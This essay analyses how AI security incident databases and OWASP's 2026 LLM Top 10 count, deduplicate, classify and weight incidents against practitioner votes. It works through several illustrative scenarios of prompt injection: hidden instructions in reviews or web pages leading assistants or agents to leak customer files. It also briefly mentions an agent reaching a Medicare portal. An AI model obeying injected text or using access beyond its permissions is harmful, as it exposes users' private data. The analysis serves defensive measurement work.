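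One person who applies the same test 900 times will probably be more consistent than 90 volunteers who apply it ten times each. But the collection then depends heavily on what that person reads and how much time he has. If he spent a month on court filings, lawyers' use of invented citations would appear to surge. Atherton and McGregor listed over-representation of publicised, English-language and easily searchable events among the biases that editors should guard against, and recommended searching local outlets, regulators' documents and other languages where possible.

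The people who know most about a security breach rarely submit it to an incident database. A consultant who helped a company recover from a breach has no public document to submit. The company could publish its own account, but its customers and competitors would then learn of the breach. The OECD's monitor doesn't depend on editors having spare time, but it also can't find a breach that no newspaper has reported.

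### What the reports leave out

Even when an event reaches the news, the reports often don't explain its cause. Paeth and colleagues, drawing on more than 750 incidents, wrote that editors frequently receive reports with no information about how the system worked or how many people it harmed. Some of that information is private, and some is permanently lost because nobody logged the system's inputs and outputs or because somebody destroyed the logs. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a NIST workshop, Turri (2026) added that causes are hard to infer from observable behaviour even in principle, since a failure may depend on the data, the model's components or the deployment setting.

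A news report may not show which vulnerability caused an incident, which is a serious problem for a ranking of security risks. Suppose a newspaper reports that a shop's chatbot gave one customer another customer's address. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a product review, which would be prompt injection. The index that finds documents for the model may have returned the wrong customer's file, which OWASP lists under vector and embedding weaknesses. Or the developer may have given the chatbot access to records it never needed, which is excessive agency. The customer's screenshot would look the same in all three cases. A wrong answer is much easier to classify, because a passenger who was given an invented refund policy can show the error by comparing it with the airline's real policy.

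News-based counts may therefore over-represent categories that an outsider can recognise, such as misinformation, relative to those that only someone with the logs can confirm, such as prompt injection. This could explain part of the gap between OWASP's incident corpus and its voters' views. Testing this hypothesis would require a set of incidents whose causes investigators had established.

Paeth and colleagues also described events that are hard to divide into incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to do harm, and an editor could count one incident or one per family. The database has a single entry. Likewise, a popular chatbot that rarely invents facts may still mislead thousands of people, most of whom will never appear in a newspaper. As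 with CVE records, the number of entries is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

### Waves of attention

In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) studied how the subjects of reports in the AI Incident Database changed between 1996 and 2024. They were business students doing a course project, and nobody had reviewed or replicated their results. They used software to represent each report's content as numbers and group similar reports, then compared the groups from one period to the next.

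Robots were one of the most prominent groups between 2015 and 2018, but coverage of them then fell sharply. By 2019 the focus had moved to systems with broader social effects, such as software that predicts where crimes will happen. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. Self-driving cars were prominent throughout. Chen and colleagues interpreted the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' interests, but someone who saw only the counts might conclude that robots had become safer.

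Some waves of reports do reflect real events. Far more people used chatbots in 2023 than in 2021, so more failures were likely. But a count of reports can't separate the effects of more use, riskier products and editors telling reporters to find AI stories. An OECD presentation of the monitor's data suggested that general interest in AI plays a large part, because reported incidents had risen while their rate relative to all AI events in the news had stayed stable.

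Changes in the databases themselves can also produce waves. Chen and colleagues attributed a drop in reports for 2022 to limits in data collection. Yet at the end of that year, the AI Incident Database announced that its number of incidents had more than doubled during 2022. Both statements could be true if the editors spent much of the year adding older events, which would raise the 2022 count by date of entry but not by date of publication.

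The low figure also affects later comparisons. TIME reported that incidents involving malicious use of AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. If the database was still missing reports from 2022, part of that increase comes from the undercount. The OECD's monitor has a similar problem because its maintainers replaced the method for classifying events in November 2024. Until they finish reclassifying the older records, a change across that date may come from the new method.

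Some analysts use shares to avoid the problem of growing totals. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divided the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracked each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares grew, some rose and fell, and others declined. This method removes the effect of a general increase in AI news, but each theme's share also depends on how much coverage the others get. If privacy stories rise from 100 to 150 a year while stories about faked videos rise from 100 to 450, privacy's share of the two falls from a half to a quarter.

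### Reporting delay

Some events become public only long after they happen. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back to April. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an event from May. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of the incident 84 days later, on 10 September.

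The AI Incident Database dates an incident by when the harmful event happened, if the editors can establish that. An event from June that becomes public in September is therefore added to June's total, even if that total already looked complete. Atherton and McGregor noted that the gap between an event and its publication can last years.

This is why the counts for the latest months are too low in any series arranged by date of event. Suppose 20 breaches happen every month, of which ten become public in the same month, five in the next and five in the month after that. At the end of September, a database that records every public breach will have 20 for July, 15 for August and ten for September. Breaches will seem to have halved, although the same number happened each month. By the end of November, the count for September will also have reached 20, and the apparent decline will have moved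 to October and November.

Ordering events by publication date avoids the false decline but puts events in the wrong months. The OECD's monitor roughly does this because it follows the news. It collects articles about an event for four days after Event Registry first registers it, and the OECD warned that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A breach from May that a company confirms in September would probably appear as a September event, or as a second event if the press had already covered it in May. If several companies disclosed earlier breaches in the same week, the data would appear to show a wave of attacks that week.

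The delay also differs between kinds of event, so it can change the order of a ranking as well as the level of a trend. The airline passenger posts his screenshot the same evening. A company that discovers a breach has to find out what happened, repair the system and consult its lawyers before it tells anyone. A corpus will therefore contain most of the recent invented answers that will ever become public, but a much smaller proportion of the recent breaches. OWASP published its latest list in August 2026, so its corpus is very unlikely to have included the access to the Medicare portal in June.

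## Merging, filtering and classifying the records

Vulnerability databases and incident databases miss different events, so it makes sense to combine them, as OWASP did for its 2026 list. Before the combined records can be counted, somebody has to decide which to include, which describe the same event and which risk category each belongs to. These decisions can change the ranking of the categories even if every record is accurate.

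### From many sources to one dataset

The open dataset genai-incidents, published under the GitHub account emmanuelgjr, illustrates the decisions involved in merging, filtering and classifying records. Its documentation, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, explains each step. A release post of the same title gave the total as 7,725 records, close to the 7,714 in OWASP's corpus, but similar totals don't show that OWASP used this dataset.

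Programs collect most of the records from public sources. They search the NVD, GitHub's advisories, OSV and other vulnerability databases for 56 keywords. They take security-related incidents from the AI Incident Database and more records from AIAAIC, the OECD's monitor and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The dataset also includes research papers, AI companies' threat reports and posts from dozens of security researchers and firms.

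Some records describe parts of testing tools rather than events. Developers use NVIDIA's garak and a similar tool, promptfoo, to test language models for weaknesses. Garak consists of automated tests called probes, each of which tries a type of attack. The dataset has one record for every garak probe and one for every promptfoo plug-in or strategy.

A record qualifies for the dataset if it describes at least one of the following:

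- a real-world exploitation, breach or misuse of a generative AI system or agent
- a published vulnerability in AI software
- a researcher's attack with a credible proof and a public write-up
- a red-team finding with enough detail for others to reproduce it

Every record also needs a link that readers can check. The rule excludes harms from bias or unfairness unless they have a security element, such as stolen data or a compromised account.

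This rule makes sense for a reference library, because a security team wants to know about attacks that could work, not only those that already have. It is less suitable for counting incidents. Suppose a researcher tricks the email assistant on her own test account, the vendor publishes the flaw, a stranger uses the same trick to steal a client's tax return from the accountants, and NVIDIA adds a probe that imitates it. All four events could enter the dataset as "incidents", although only one client was harmed.

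The table shows, with invented numbers, how this could affect a ranking.

| What the record describes | Prompt injection | Sensitive information disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| An event at a real organisation | 10 | 30 |
| A published flaw | 30 | 15 |
| A demonstration | 35 | 12 |
| A test in a scanning tool | 25 | 3 |
| All records | 100 | 60 |

Prompt injection leads 100 to 60 in the full count but trails 10 to 30 among events at real organisations. A real dataset could well be skewed the same way, because people can word an injected instruction in countless ways and each wording can become a new demonstration or test.

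Users can separate these types with a field that labels each record as real-world, research, red-team, vulnerability disclosure, threat report or policy, but the example code in the release post selects every record labelled as prompt injection, whatever its type. The dataset's website, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, describes all of the more than 7,000 entries as incidents and charts them by year, by OWASP category and by "most-targeted" vendor or product. A vendor that pays generous bounties for reports of flaws could rank high on the vendor chart even if it had never been attacked.

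### Finding duplicates

The theft of the tax return might reach the dataset through a newspaper story, the vendor's advisory and a security firm's blog. To avoid counting it three times, a program compares the records and merges any that match. It looks for the following, in this order, and stops at the first match:

1. the same CVE identifier
2. the same identifier from a source database, such as an AI Incident Database number
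3. the same web address among the references, after the program has standardised its format
4. a similar title, with dates no more than a year apart

After each merger, the program checks for matches again, because the combined record may match others. For example, a blog post that lists two CVEs could match the records of two separate flaws, and the program would then merge all three into one.

If criminals use one flaw against three companies and each company's record cites the flaw's CVE, the program will merge the three attacks into one. Web addresses can cause the same error, because records of five unrelated attacks would match if they all cited the same monthly round-up.

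Matching records by title can miss duplicates and can also merge separate incidents. The program would probably not match "Email assistant leaks client's tax return" with "Accountancy firm hit by AI breach", though they could be the same event. It might well match two stories headlined "Chatbot leaks customer data" that are about different shops.

These errors don't affect every category equally. Vulnerability records usually share an identifier, while news stories about an invented refund policy may share only their subject. Suppose 40 misinformation events leave an average of 1.5 records each after merging, and 50 prompt-injection events leave one each. Misinformation would then rank higher, with 60 records to 50, even though it was less common.

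Even with perfect matching, a database needs a rule for repeated failures. In the AI Incident Database, a variant is an event with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident. Editors group variants under the first incident reported. If the same email assistant leaked files from 50 accountancy firms in the same way, the database could have one incident with 49 variants. This avoids a repetitive list, but anyone measuring how often a failure happens has to count the variants too.

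### What a merged record keeps

When records in genai-incidents disagree about severity, the merged record keeps the highest rating. A team deciding which flaws to investigate may prefer this, since missing a serious flaw can be worse than checking a minor one. However, it makes well-publicised events look worse. Suppose an event deserves a rating of medium and each source has an independent 20% chance of rating it high by mistake. The merged rating will be wrong 20% of the time with one source, 49% with three and 67% with five. A difference in average severity between two categories would therefore partly reflect how much people wrote about each.

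Dates can go wrong in a similar way, because the program chooses a full date over a year alone. If one source gives 2025 for an attack and another gives the day in January 2026 when a newspaper reported it, the merged record could have the wrong year. The dataset has a separate field for the disclosure date, which prevents this error when the sources make clear which date is which.

Each record can also have several categories from OWASP's 2025 list, and a merged record keeps every category its sources had. So a mistaken label from one source stays in the merged record even if four other sources had the right one. According to the documentation, contributors should leave a category blank if they are unsure. This avoids guesses, but it will lower the count for any category that is hard to recognise from outside, as prompt injection often is.

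Each record belongs to a quality tier: curated, reviewed or auto. A researcher can repeat a count with only the better-checked records. If the order of the categories stays the same, automatic processing is less likely to have produced it. But curators probably check famous cases first, so the best-checked records are not a random sample. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen records from the auto tier would give a better estimate of how many errors it contains.

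### Separating harm from demonstrations

The Agent Incident Registry, run by the security vendor Enkrypt AI, includes only events that involve AI agents but classifies them more carefully. According to Enkrypt AI's *About AIR* (2026), counts that mix realised harm with demonstrated capability are meaningless.

The registry sorts events into four classes: attacks, misuse and campaigns observed "in the wild"; safety failures, which no adversary triggered; disclosed vulnerabilities; and research demonstrations. Curators record separately whether a real party suffered harm, because an event's class doesn't determine this. According to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, an attack in the wild can fail, and research on a live system can have real consequences.

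The table applies these rules to six versions of the email case.

| Event | Class | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send him a client's tax return | In the wild | Yes |
| The same, but a bookkeeper cancels the message in time | In the wild | No |
| With no attacker involved, the assistant sends the tax return to the wrong client | Safety failure | Yes |
| The vendor publishes the flaw before anyone has used it | Disclosed vulnerability | No |
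| A researcher gets the assistant to forward an invoice from her own test account | Research demonstration | No |
| A researcher tests the live service and exposes another customer's file | Research demonstration | Yes |

All six could count as incidents in genai-incidents. In the registry, two are attacks in the wild and three caused realised harm, but only one falls in both groups. The right count depends on whether the reader wants to know what criminals do or what harms customers.

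Enkrypt AI also tries to keep its searches from favouring particular attacks. Its staff gather leads by type of source, such as court filings or CVE feeds, and never by type of attack. This seems a good precaution, because a search for "prompt injection" would mostly find prompt injection. A rule-based program then classifies each record, and a curator reviews it and explains any change in writing. According to Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* (2026), curators also resolve duplicates by hand, using titles, quotations, sources and codenames. Each record needs a source that they have retrieved and a sentence quoted from it. They set aside any lead they can't verify and don't count it.

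An outsider can check the records in the registry but can't easily see what is missing. Enkrypt AI itself warned that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The company has a commercial interest in showing that agents are risky, and the registry uses the company's own 17 risk categories. There is no sign that this has distorted the records, but until the company releases an open licence, independent researchers need its permission to republish the data to test alternatives. The registry also can't replace OWASP's corpus, because it leaves out harmful statements by chatbots that take no action.

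The idea of recording harm separately predates the registry. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguished harm that had occurred from harm that might occur. CSET's annotators later applied this scheme to part of the AI Incident Database. As of 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with these classifications, out of more than 750.

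Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. An event counted as AI harm only if it had an identifiable victim and a direct link to an AI system's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show the results with and without this filter.

| Sector | All classified incidents | Those that met the definition of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
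| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |

With the filter, transportation overtakes the arts, and law enforcement overtakes retail. The differences are only one or two incidents, and the data cover all kinds of AI, so they are weak evidence of which sector is riskiest. But they show that a definition can change a ranking even when the underlying events stay the same.

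### One event in several categories

If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it by sending him a customer's medical records, the incident falls under prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. A single-label rule counts the incident in only one of these categories, while a multi-label rule counts it in all three.

The choice matters most when such events are common. Imagine a corpus of 100 events:

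- In 40, injected text leads an agent to leak data, as above.
- In 25, an agent does damage without any attacker, because it had permissions it didn't need.
- In 20, confidential data leak without an attack or an agent.
- In 15, injected text makes a chatbot insult a customer.

| Rule | Prompt injection | Excessive agency | Sensitive information disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, by cause | 55 | 25 | 20 | 100 |
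| One label, by consequence | 15 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| Every label that applies | 55 | 65 | 60 | 180 |

Each rule ranks a different category first, even though the events are classified correctly. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the ranking.

Because an event can have several labels, excessive agency applies to 65% of the events but accounts for only 36% of the labels. Some analysts would give each event a total weight of one and divide it equally among its labels. Excessive agency would still lead, with 38 against 33 for information disclosure and 28 for prompt injection, but equal division assumes that the weaknesses labelled in each event contributed equally to it.

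Counting an incident under several labels seems better for choosing safeguards. The hospital could have prevented the leak by limiting which records the agent could read, even if it had no way to stop the injection, and labelling the incident only by its cause would hide that. In a ranking, though, using several labels favours any category that accompanies many kinds of attack. Publishing the counts under both rules would let readers see which positions in the ranking depend on the choice of rule.

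### How well people and models agree

Reading thousands of records by hand is slow, so people increasingly use language models to classify them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the AI Incident Database. The model summarises each incident and assigns risk categories in one request, and rates the severity of the harm in a second. The second request contains only the structured facts, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. Spot-checks still suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

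That tool became MIT's AI Incident Tracker, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported a small test of it. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents and classified each by severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad domain of risk and narrower subdomain. They then discussed their differences and agreed on answers, which the researchers used to score eight language models.

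The reviewers often disagreed with each other before the discussion. For severity, their agreement was 0.31 on a measure called quadratic weighted kappa. It can be written as:

κ = 1 − D₁/D₀

D₁ is the average squared distance between the two reviewers' ratings of the same item. D₀ is the average squared distance expected if their ratings were paired at random. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Because the distances are squared, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one point. A value of 0.31 means that the reviewers' average squared disagreement was 69% of the amount expected by chance. They agreed more on the legal risk level, where the value was 0.56.

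MIT gave several possible reasons for the reviewers' disagreement, including incomplete reports and differences in experience. Clearer instructions might remove some of it. But if a report omits how much money a victim lost, two careful reviewers can reasonably give different ratings.

Without any changes to their instructions, several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, cause and domain. The legal risk level was much harder to classify, and four of the eight models had a negative kappa, which means their agreement was worse than chance. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level on all five classifications.

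That result is encouraging but weak. With ten incidents, changing one classification moves the rate of exact matches by ten percentage points. Each reviewer gave 100 severity ratings, one for each of ten types of harm per incident, but these still came from only ten events. The researchers also used the same ten incidents to develop the clarifications and to calculate the final score, so the instructions may work less well on new incidents. MIT plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside for checking.

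The comparison with humans may also make the models look too accurate relative to the reviewers. MIT compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the agreed answers. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their errors are independent and the agreed answer is always right, the reviewers would agree with each other only 68% of the time. A model that matched the agreed answer 70% of the time would appear to beat the human level, although each reviewer was right more often. Scoring the reviewers' original answers against the agreed ones would give a fairer comparison, as long as one reviewer hadn't just persuaded the other.

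None of the five classifications used OWASP's categories, so the test doesn't measure how accurately a model recognises prompt injection. MIT also required the models to choose one category within each scheme, which leaves the problem of overlapping categories unsolved.

### Correcting for classifier errors

If researchers know how often a classifier makes mistakes, they can correct its totals. The correction treats each category as a yes-or-no question and uses four quantities:

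- p is the true share of records that belong to the category.
- q is the share that the classifier puts in the category.
- Se, the sensitivity, is the proportion of records truly in the category that the classifier finds.
- Sp, the specificity, is the proportion of records outside the category that the classifier correctly leaves out.

The classifier's total includes the records it correctly finds and those it wrongly adds:

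q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

The formula requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1, meaning the classifier does better than guessing. Suppose a classifier puts 10% of records in a category, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Then p = 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067. In a corpus of 1,000 records, the classifier would label 100, about 53 correctly and 47 incorrectly, and miss about 13 of the 67 true cases.

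False alarms outnumber misses here because most records are outside the category, and even a 5% error rate among them produces many wrong labels. If a category has few true cases, most of the records counted in it could be false alarms.

The correction can reverse a ranking if the classifier is more accurate on one category than another. Suppose the figures above are for misinformation, and the classifier puts 9% of records under prompt injection. It often misses injection because news reports don't give the cause, so its sensitivity is only 0.60, but it rarely labels other records as injection, so its specificity is 0.99. The corrected share is 0.08/0.59, or about 13.6%. The correction moves prompt injection from slightly behind misinformation to twice its share.

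However, the correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the specificity for misinformation were 0.92 instead of 0.95, its corrected share would be 2.8%. At 0.98, it would be 10.3%. Measuring specificity to within three percentage points would take about 200 hand-checked records from outside the category, and every other category would need similar work. These records should also come from the corpus, since a classifier that does well on detailed security advisories may do badly on short news stories.

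If each record gets only one label, an error that removes it from one category adds it to another. Researchers then need a table of how often the classifier gives each label to records of each true category, and must solve for all ten shares together. In either case, the correction improves the totals but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong. It also assumes that the hand-checked answers are correct, which is doubtful when two experts agree as little as MIT's did on severity.

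### Records that nobody could classify

Some records contain too little information for any classifier to sort. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that OWASP's project built classifiers to read its 7,714 records and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075 (13.9%) could belong to any category.

Suppose a category has 5% of the classified records, which is about 332. If none of the unclassified records belong to it, its share of the whole corpus is 332/7,714, or about 4.3%. If all of them do, its share is (332 + 1,075)/7,714, or about 18.2%. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anywhere between these bounds, even if the classifiers labeled all the other records correctly.

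By the same arithmetic, a category could overtake any other that leads it by fewer than 1,075 records, or 16.2% of the classified total. In a list of ten categories, many pairs are probably closer than that.

The upper bound is very unlikely, since every vague record would have to be about the same risk. But the unclassified records may not resemble the classified ones. News reports often leave out the cause of an event, so the unclassified records could contain more prompt injection than the rest of the corpus.

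A modest amount of extra work would narrow the range considerably. Suppose investigators chose 100 of the 1,075 unclassified records at random, contacted the organisations involved and classified all 100. If 12 belonged to the category, a standard 95% confidence interval for its share of the unclassified records would be about 7% to 20%. Its share of the whole corpus would then be between about 5.3% and 7.1%, instead of between 4.3% and 18.2%. In practice, the range would be wider because some organisations wouldn't answer and some logs would be gone.

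## Combining incident counts with expert votes

Once OWASP had a total for each category, it had to decide how much weight to give those totals relative to practitioners' votes. For the LLM list, it gave most of the weight to the votes. OWASP does nearly the opposite for its older Top 10, which covers web applications, and fills most of the places from test data.

### The Top 10 for web applications

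OWASP's current web list, the 2025 edition, takes eight of its ten categories from data and two from a survey of practitioners, according to Radboud University's lecture slides *OWASP Top Ten*. Aram Hovsepyan, an OWASP contributor, said in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* that a dozen organisations supplied data on nearly 3 million applications and that 221 security experts answered the survey.

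OWASP asked for the number of applications tested in each year from 2021, and the number that had at least one instance of a given weakness. The incidence rate is the share of tested applications with that weakness. In Information Security Buzz's example, an application counts the same whether it has four instances of the weakness or 4,000.

Ranking vulnerabilities by number of findings can reverse the order given by number of affected applications. Suppose testers examine 1,000 applications. They find a missing permission check once in each of 300 applications, and a careless error message 50 times in each of 20. The error message has more findings, 1,000 to 300, but it affects only 2% of the applications, while the missing check affects 30%. The number of findings also depends on the testing method, since a scanner may list the same fault on every page of a site, while a human tester would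 report it once.

To calculate an incidence rate, OWASP needs to know how many applications testers examined and found clean. Its corpus for LLM applications lacks this count because vulnerability and incident databases list only failures. The corpus can show that one category has more records than another, but not what share of applications either one affects.

OWASP adds a survey to the web data because it may take years before testers can reliably look for a new weakness at scale, and for some weaknesses they may never be able to. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them, is an example from the 2021 edition. Testers had looked for it more than for the average weakness and found it relatively rarely. But it came first in the survey, and OWASP ranked it tenth because practitioners were "telling us this is important".

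Software supply chain failures, which include compromised components that developers download, ranked high in both the 2025 vote and the test data. Half of the respondents ranked the category first, and it had the highest average incidence rate, 5.19%, as Socket reported. It still came third on the list, so neither figure alone decided its place. Only 11 CVEs mapped to it, which suggests that a ranking by public vulnerability records would have put it far too low.

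Under this system, voters can add up to two categories that are missing from the data. The LLM project instead used both the data and the votes to rank every category.

### The 2026 method for LLM applications

Hundreds of practitioners voted on the risks, and classifiers sorted 6,639 of the 7,714 records in the corpus. The project gave the vote 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders said that the list is a consensus product and that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. They told ReversingLabs that a 25% weight could move an entry by a tier when perception and evidence were far apart, but would not let imperfect data rewrite the list.

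OWASP's announcement and the reports by Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine, ReversingLabs and Invicti don't give the exact number of voters, the dates the corpus covers, the accuracy of the classifiers or the formula that combined the vote with the incident counts. They describe most of the results in words. The table shows what they reported about the vote and the counts for each category.

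| Category | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First | Outside the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agrees with the incidents | Agree with the vote |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Pushed it up | Pushed it up |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |
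| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Pushed it up | Not reported |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom | Near the top |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Not reported | Not reported |

Eight of the ten categories changed rank, but six kept the same order relative to one another as in 2025. The other four are excessive agency, unbounded consumption, misinformation and improper output handling. Of these, misinformation is the only one whose move the reports attribute to incidents alone. Help Net Security attributed the rise of unbounded consumption to practitioners, who now worry more about the cost of computing, and the rise of excessive agency to both incidents and practitioners.

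If prompt injection fell outside the top ten by incidents, at least ten categories had more incidents, but only nine other categories are on OWASP's list. So at least one category that OWASP left off had more recorded incidents than prompt injection, which it ranked first, unless the count included a catch-all heading such as "other". None of the reports names the omitted category.

Invicti described the gap for misinformation as the widest on the list. That is hard to reconcile with prompt injection, whose two ranks were at least ten places apart. If the vote covered only ten categories, the largest possible gap would be nine places, between first and last. Either the voters ranked more than ten categories, or OWASP measured the gap in something other than places.

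Accounts also differ on where the two sources agreed best. Invicti called sensitive information disclosure the only entry on which they fully agreed. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, said the sources agreed most clearly on excessive agency. The first statement may be about rank and the second about the direction of change, but confirming that would require the numbers.

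The incident total for excessive agency also depends on where OWASP draws the boundary between this list and its separate Top 10 for agents. The project leaders place a risk on the agent list once the model can act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The accountants' email assistant is close to that boundary, and Respan noted that many other real incidents are as well. A stricter boundary would probably remove records from excessive agency, the category whose rise OWASP linked to agents.

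### Testing the arithmetic

A simple way to combine two rankings is to average each category's ranks, using the project's weights:

combined rank = 0.75 × vote rank + 0.25 × incident rank

The category with the lowest score ranks first. The reports place prompt injection only somewhere outside the top ten by incidents, so suppose it came 12th, and that sensitive information disclosure came second in both rankings. Prompt injection would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and sensitive information disclosure would score 2.00 and rank higher. The published list instead ranks prompt injection higher.

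Even if prompt injection ranked 11th by incidents, the best rank the reports allow, its combined score would be 3.50. To score below 2.00, it would need to rank fourth or better by incidents, or incidents would need to carry less than 10% of the weight.

Averaging ranks could produce the published order if both sources had ranked sensitive information disclosure fourth or lower. But then the category that voters ranked second would have taken second place overall unless it came 11th or lower by incidents, and none of the reports mentions such a disagreement. It seems much more likely that OWASP used another method.

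It may have averaged scores instead of ranks. A rank doesn't show how far ahead a category is, so a narrow win in the vote counts the same as a landslide. If V is a category's score in the vote and D is its score by incidents, both on a scale from 0 to 100, the combined score is:

S = 0.75V + 0.25D

The highest score now comes first. Prompt injection ranks above sensitive information disclosure if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. If it trails by 75 points on incidents, for example, it needs a lead of more than 25 points in the vote. Such a lead is possible if practitioners were nearly unanimous about prompt injection and divided about everything else.

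Some rank-based formulas would also keep prompt injection first. Suppose each category scores one point divided by its rank, so that first place is worth 1, second place 0.5 and 12th place about 0.08. Prompt injection would get 0.77 and sensitive information disclosure 0.50. However, incidents could never change which category comes first under this formula, because the winner of the vote would get at least 0.75, while a category that came second in the vote and first by incidents would get only 0.625.

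The word "tier" suggests that OWASP may instead have grouped the categories into high, middle and low tiers by vote, then moved a category by one tier if its rank by incidents was very different. That would explain why misinformation went from near the bottom to the middle. But the same rule would have moved prompt injection down from the top tier, because its two ranks were at least as many places apart.

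The project leaders may have made an exception for prompt injection. Invicti wrote that it kept first place mainly because of the "defense effect", OWASP's explanation that strong defences stop attacks before they become public incidents. That sounds like a judgement made after seeing the numbers. But ReversingLabs reported that the balance of weights determined every final ranking, which sounds like a formula. The difference matters to anyone who wants to repeat the ranking next year, because they could apply a formula to new data but not an exception.

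### What different weights would do

The next table uses invented scores for seven of the categories. The scores fit the published descriptions of the vote and the incidents, and giving the incidents a weight of 25% puts the seven categories in the same order as the published list. Many other sets of scores would do the same, so the match doesn't show that OWASP averaged scores. The last four columns give each category's position as the weight of the incidents increases.

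| Category | Vote score | Incident score | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 80 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 65 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 60 | 60 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | 55 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Hidden context exposure | 40 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
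| Misinformation | 30 | 100 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

With a 25% weight, the incident counts only swap the bottom two categories. At 50%, misinformation rises to third and prompt injection falls to fifth. Sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and supply chain never move by more than one place, so a security team could act on their positions without choosing a weight.

Prompt injection loses first place when its combined score equals that of sensitive information disclosure. If w is the weight of the incidents, this happens when:

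100 − 95w = 70 + 10w

The solution is w = 30/105, or about 29%. With these scores, a small increase over OWASP's 25% would have put a different risk at the top of the list.

That threshold also depends on how the counts become scores. If the incident scores are proportional to the number of records and a score of 100 means 1,500 records, prompt injection has 75 records and sensitive information disclosure has 1,200. An analyst might prefer to score the logarithm of the count, so that going from 10 records to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The two categories would then score about 59 and 97, and prompt injection would stay ahead until the weight on incidents reached about 44%. Either scale is valid, and the choice depends on whether an extra record should count for less in a category that already has many.

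The incidents' influence on the ranking depends on the spread of both sets of scores as well as their weights, so a weight of 25% does not necessarily give them a quarter of the influence. The vote scores in the table run from 30 to 100, so the vote can separate two categories by up to 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 points. The incident scores run from 5 to 100 and can separate them by up to 0.25 × 95 = 23.75 points. If voters had instead rated each risk out of 100 and the averages had all fallen between 60 and 85, as can easily happen when every risk on a list sounds serious, the vote could separate two categories by only 18.75 points. The incidents would then have more influence than the vote, despite having a third of its weight.

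Analysts can prevent this by rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread, or by using ranks. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, and rescaling can exaggerate trivial differences of opinion. OWASP could settle most of these questions by publishing the vote score and number of incidents for each category it considered.

### How much weight the incidents deserve

There is a standard way to choose the weight if both sources are estimates of the same thing, such as the total harm that each category causes. Let E₁ be the average squared error of the vote and E₂ the average squared error of the incident scores, across all the categories. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the weight for the incidents that gives the smallest error in the combined score is:

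w = E₁/(E₁ + E₂)

A weight of 25% for the incident scores is right if E₂ is three times E₁, meaning the incident scores are typically off by about 1.7 times as much as the vote. Nobody has measured either error, so OWASP's weight rests on expert judgement about how reliable the expert vote is.

The formula also shows why the project's stated reason matters. If the only problem were that one year of data is noisy, the project could wait for more data. Four years of similar data would cut E₂ to a quarter of its value and raise the best weight for the incidents from 25% to about 57%, assuming the risks themselves stayed the same.

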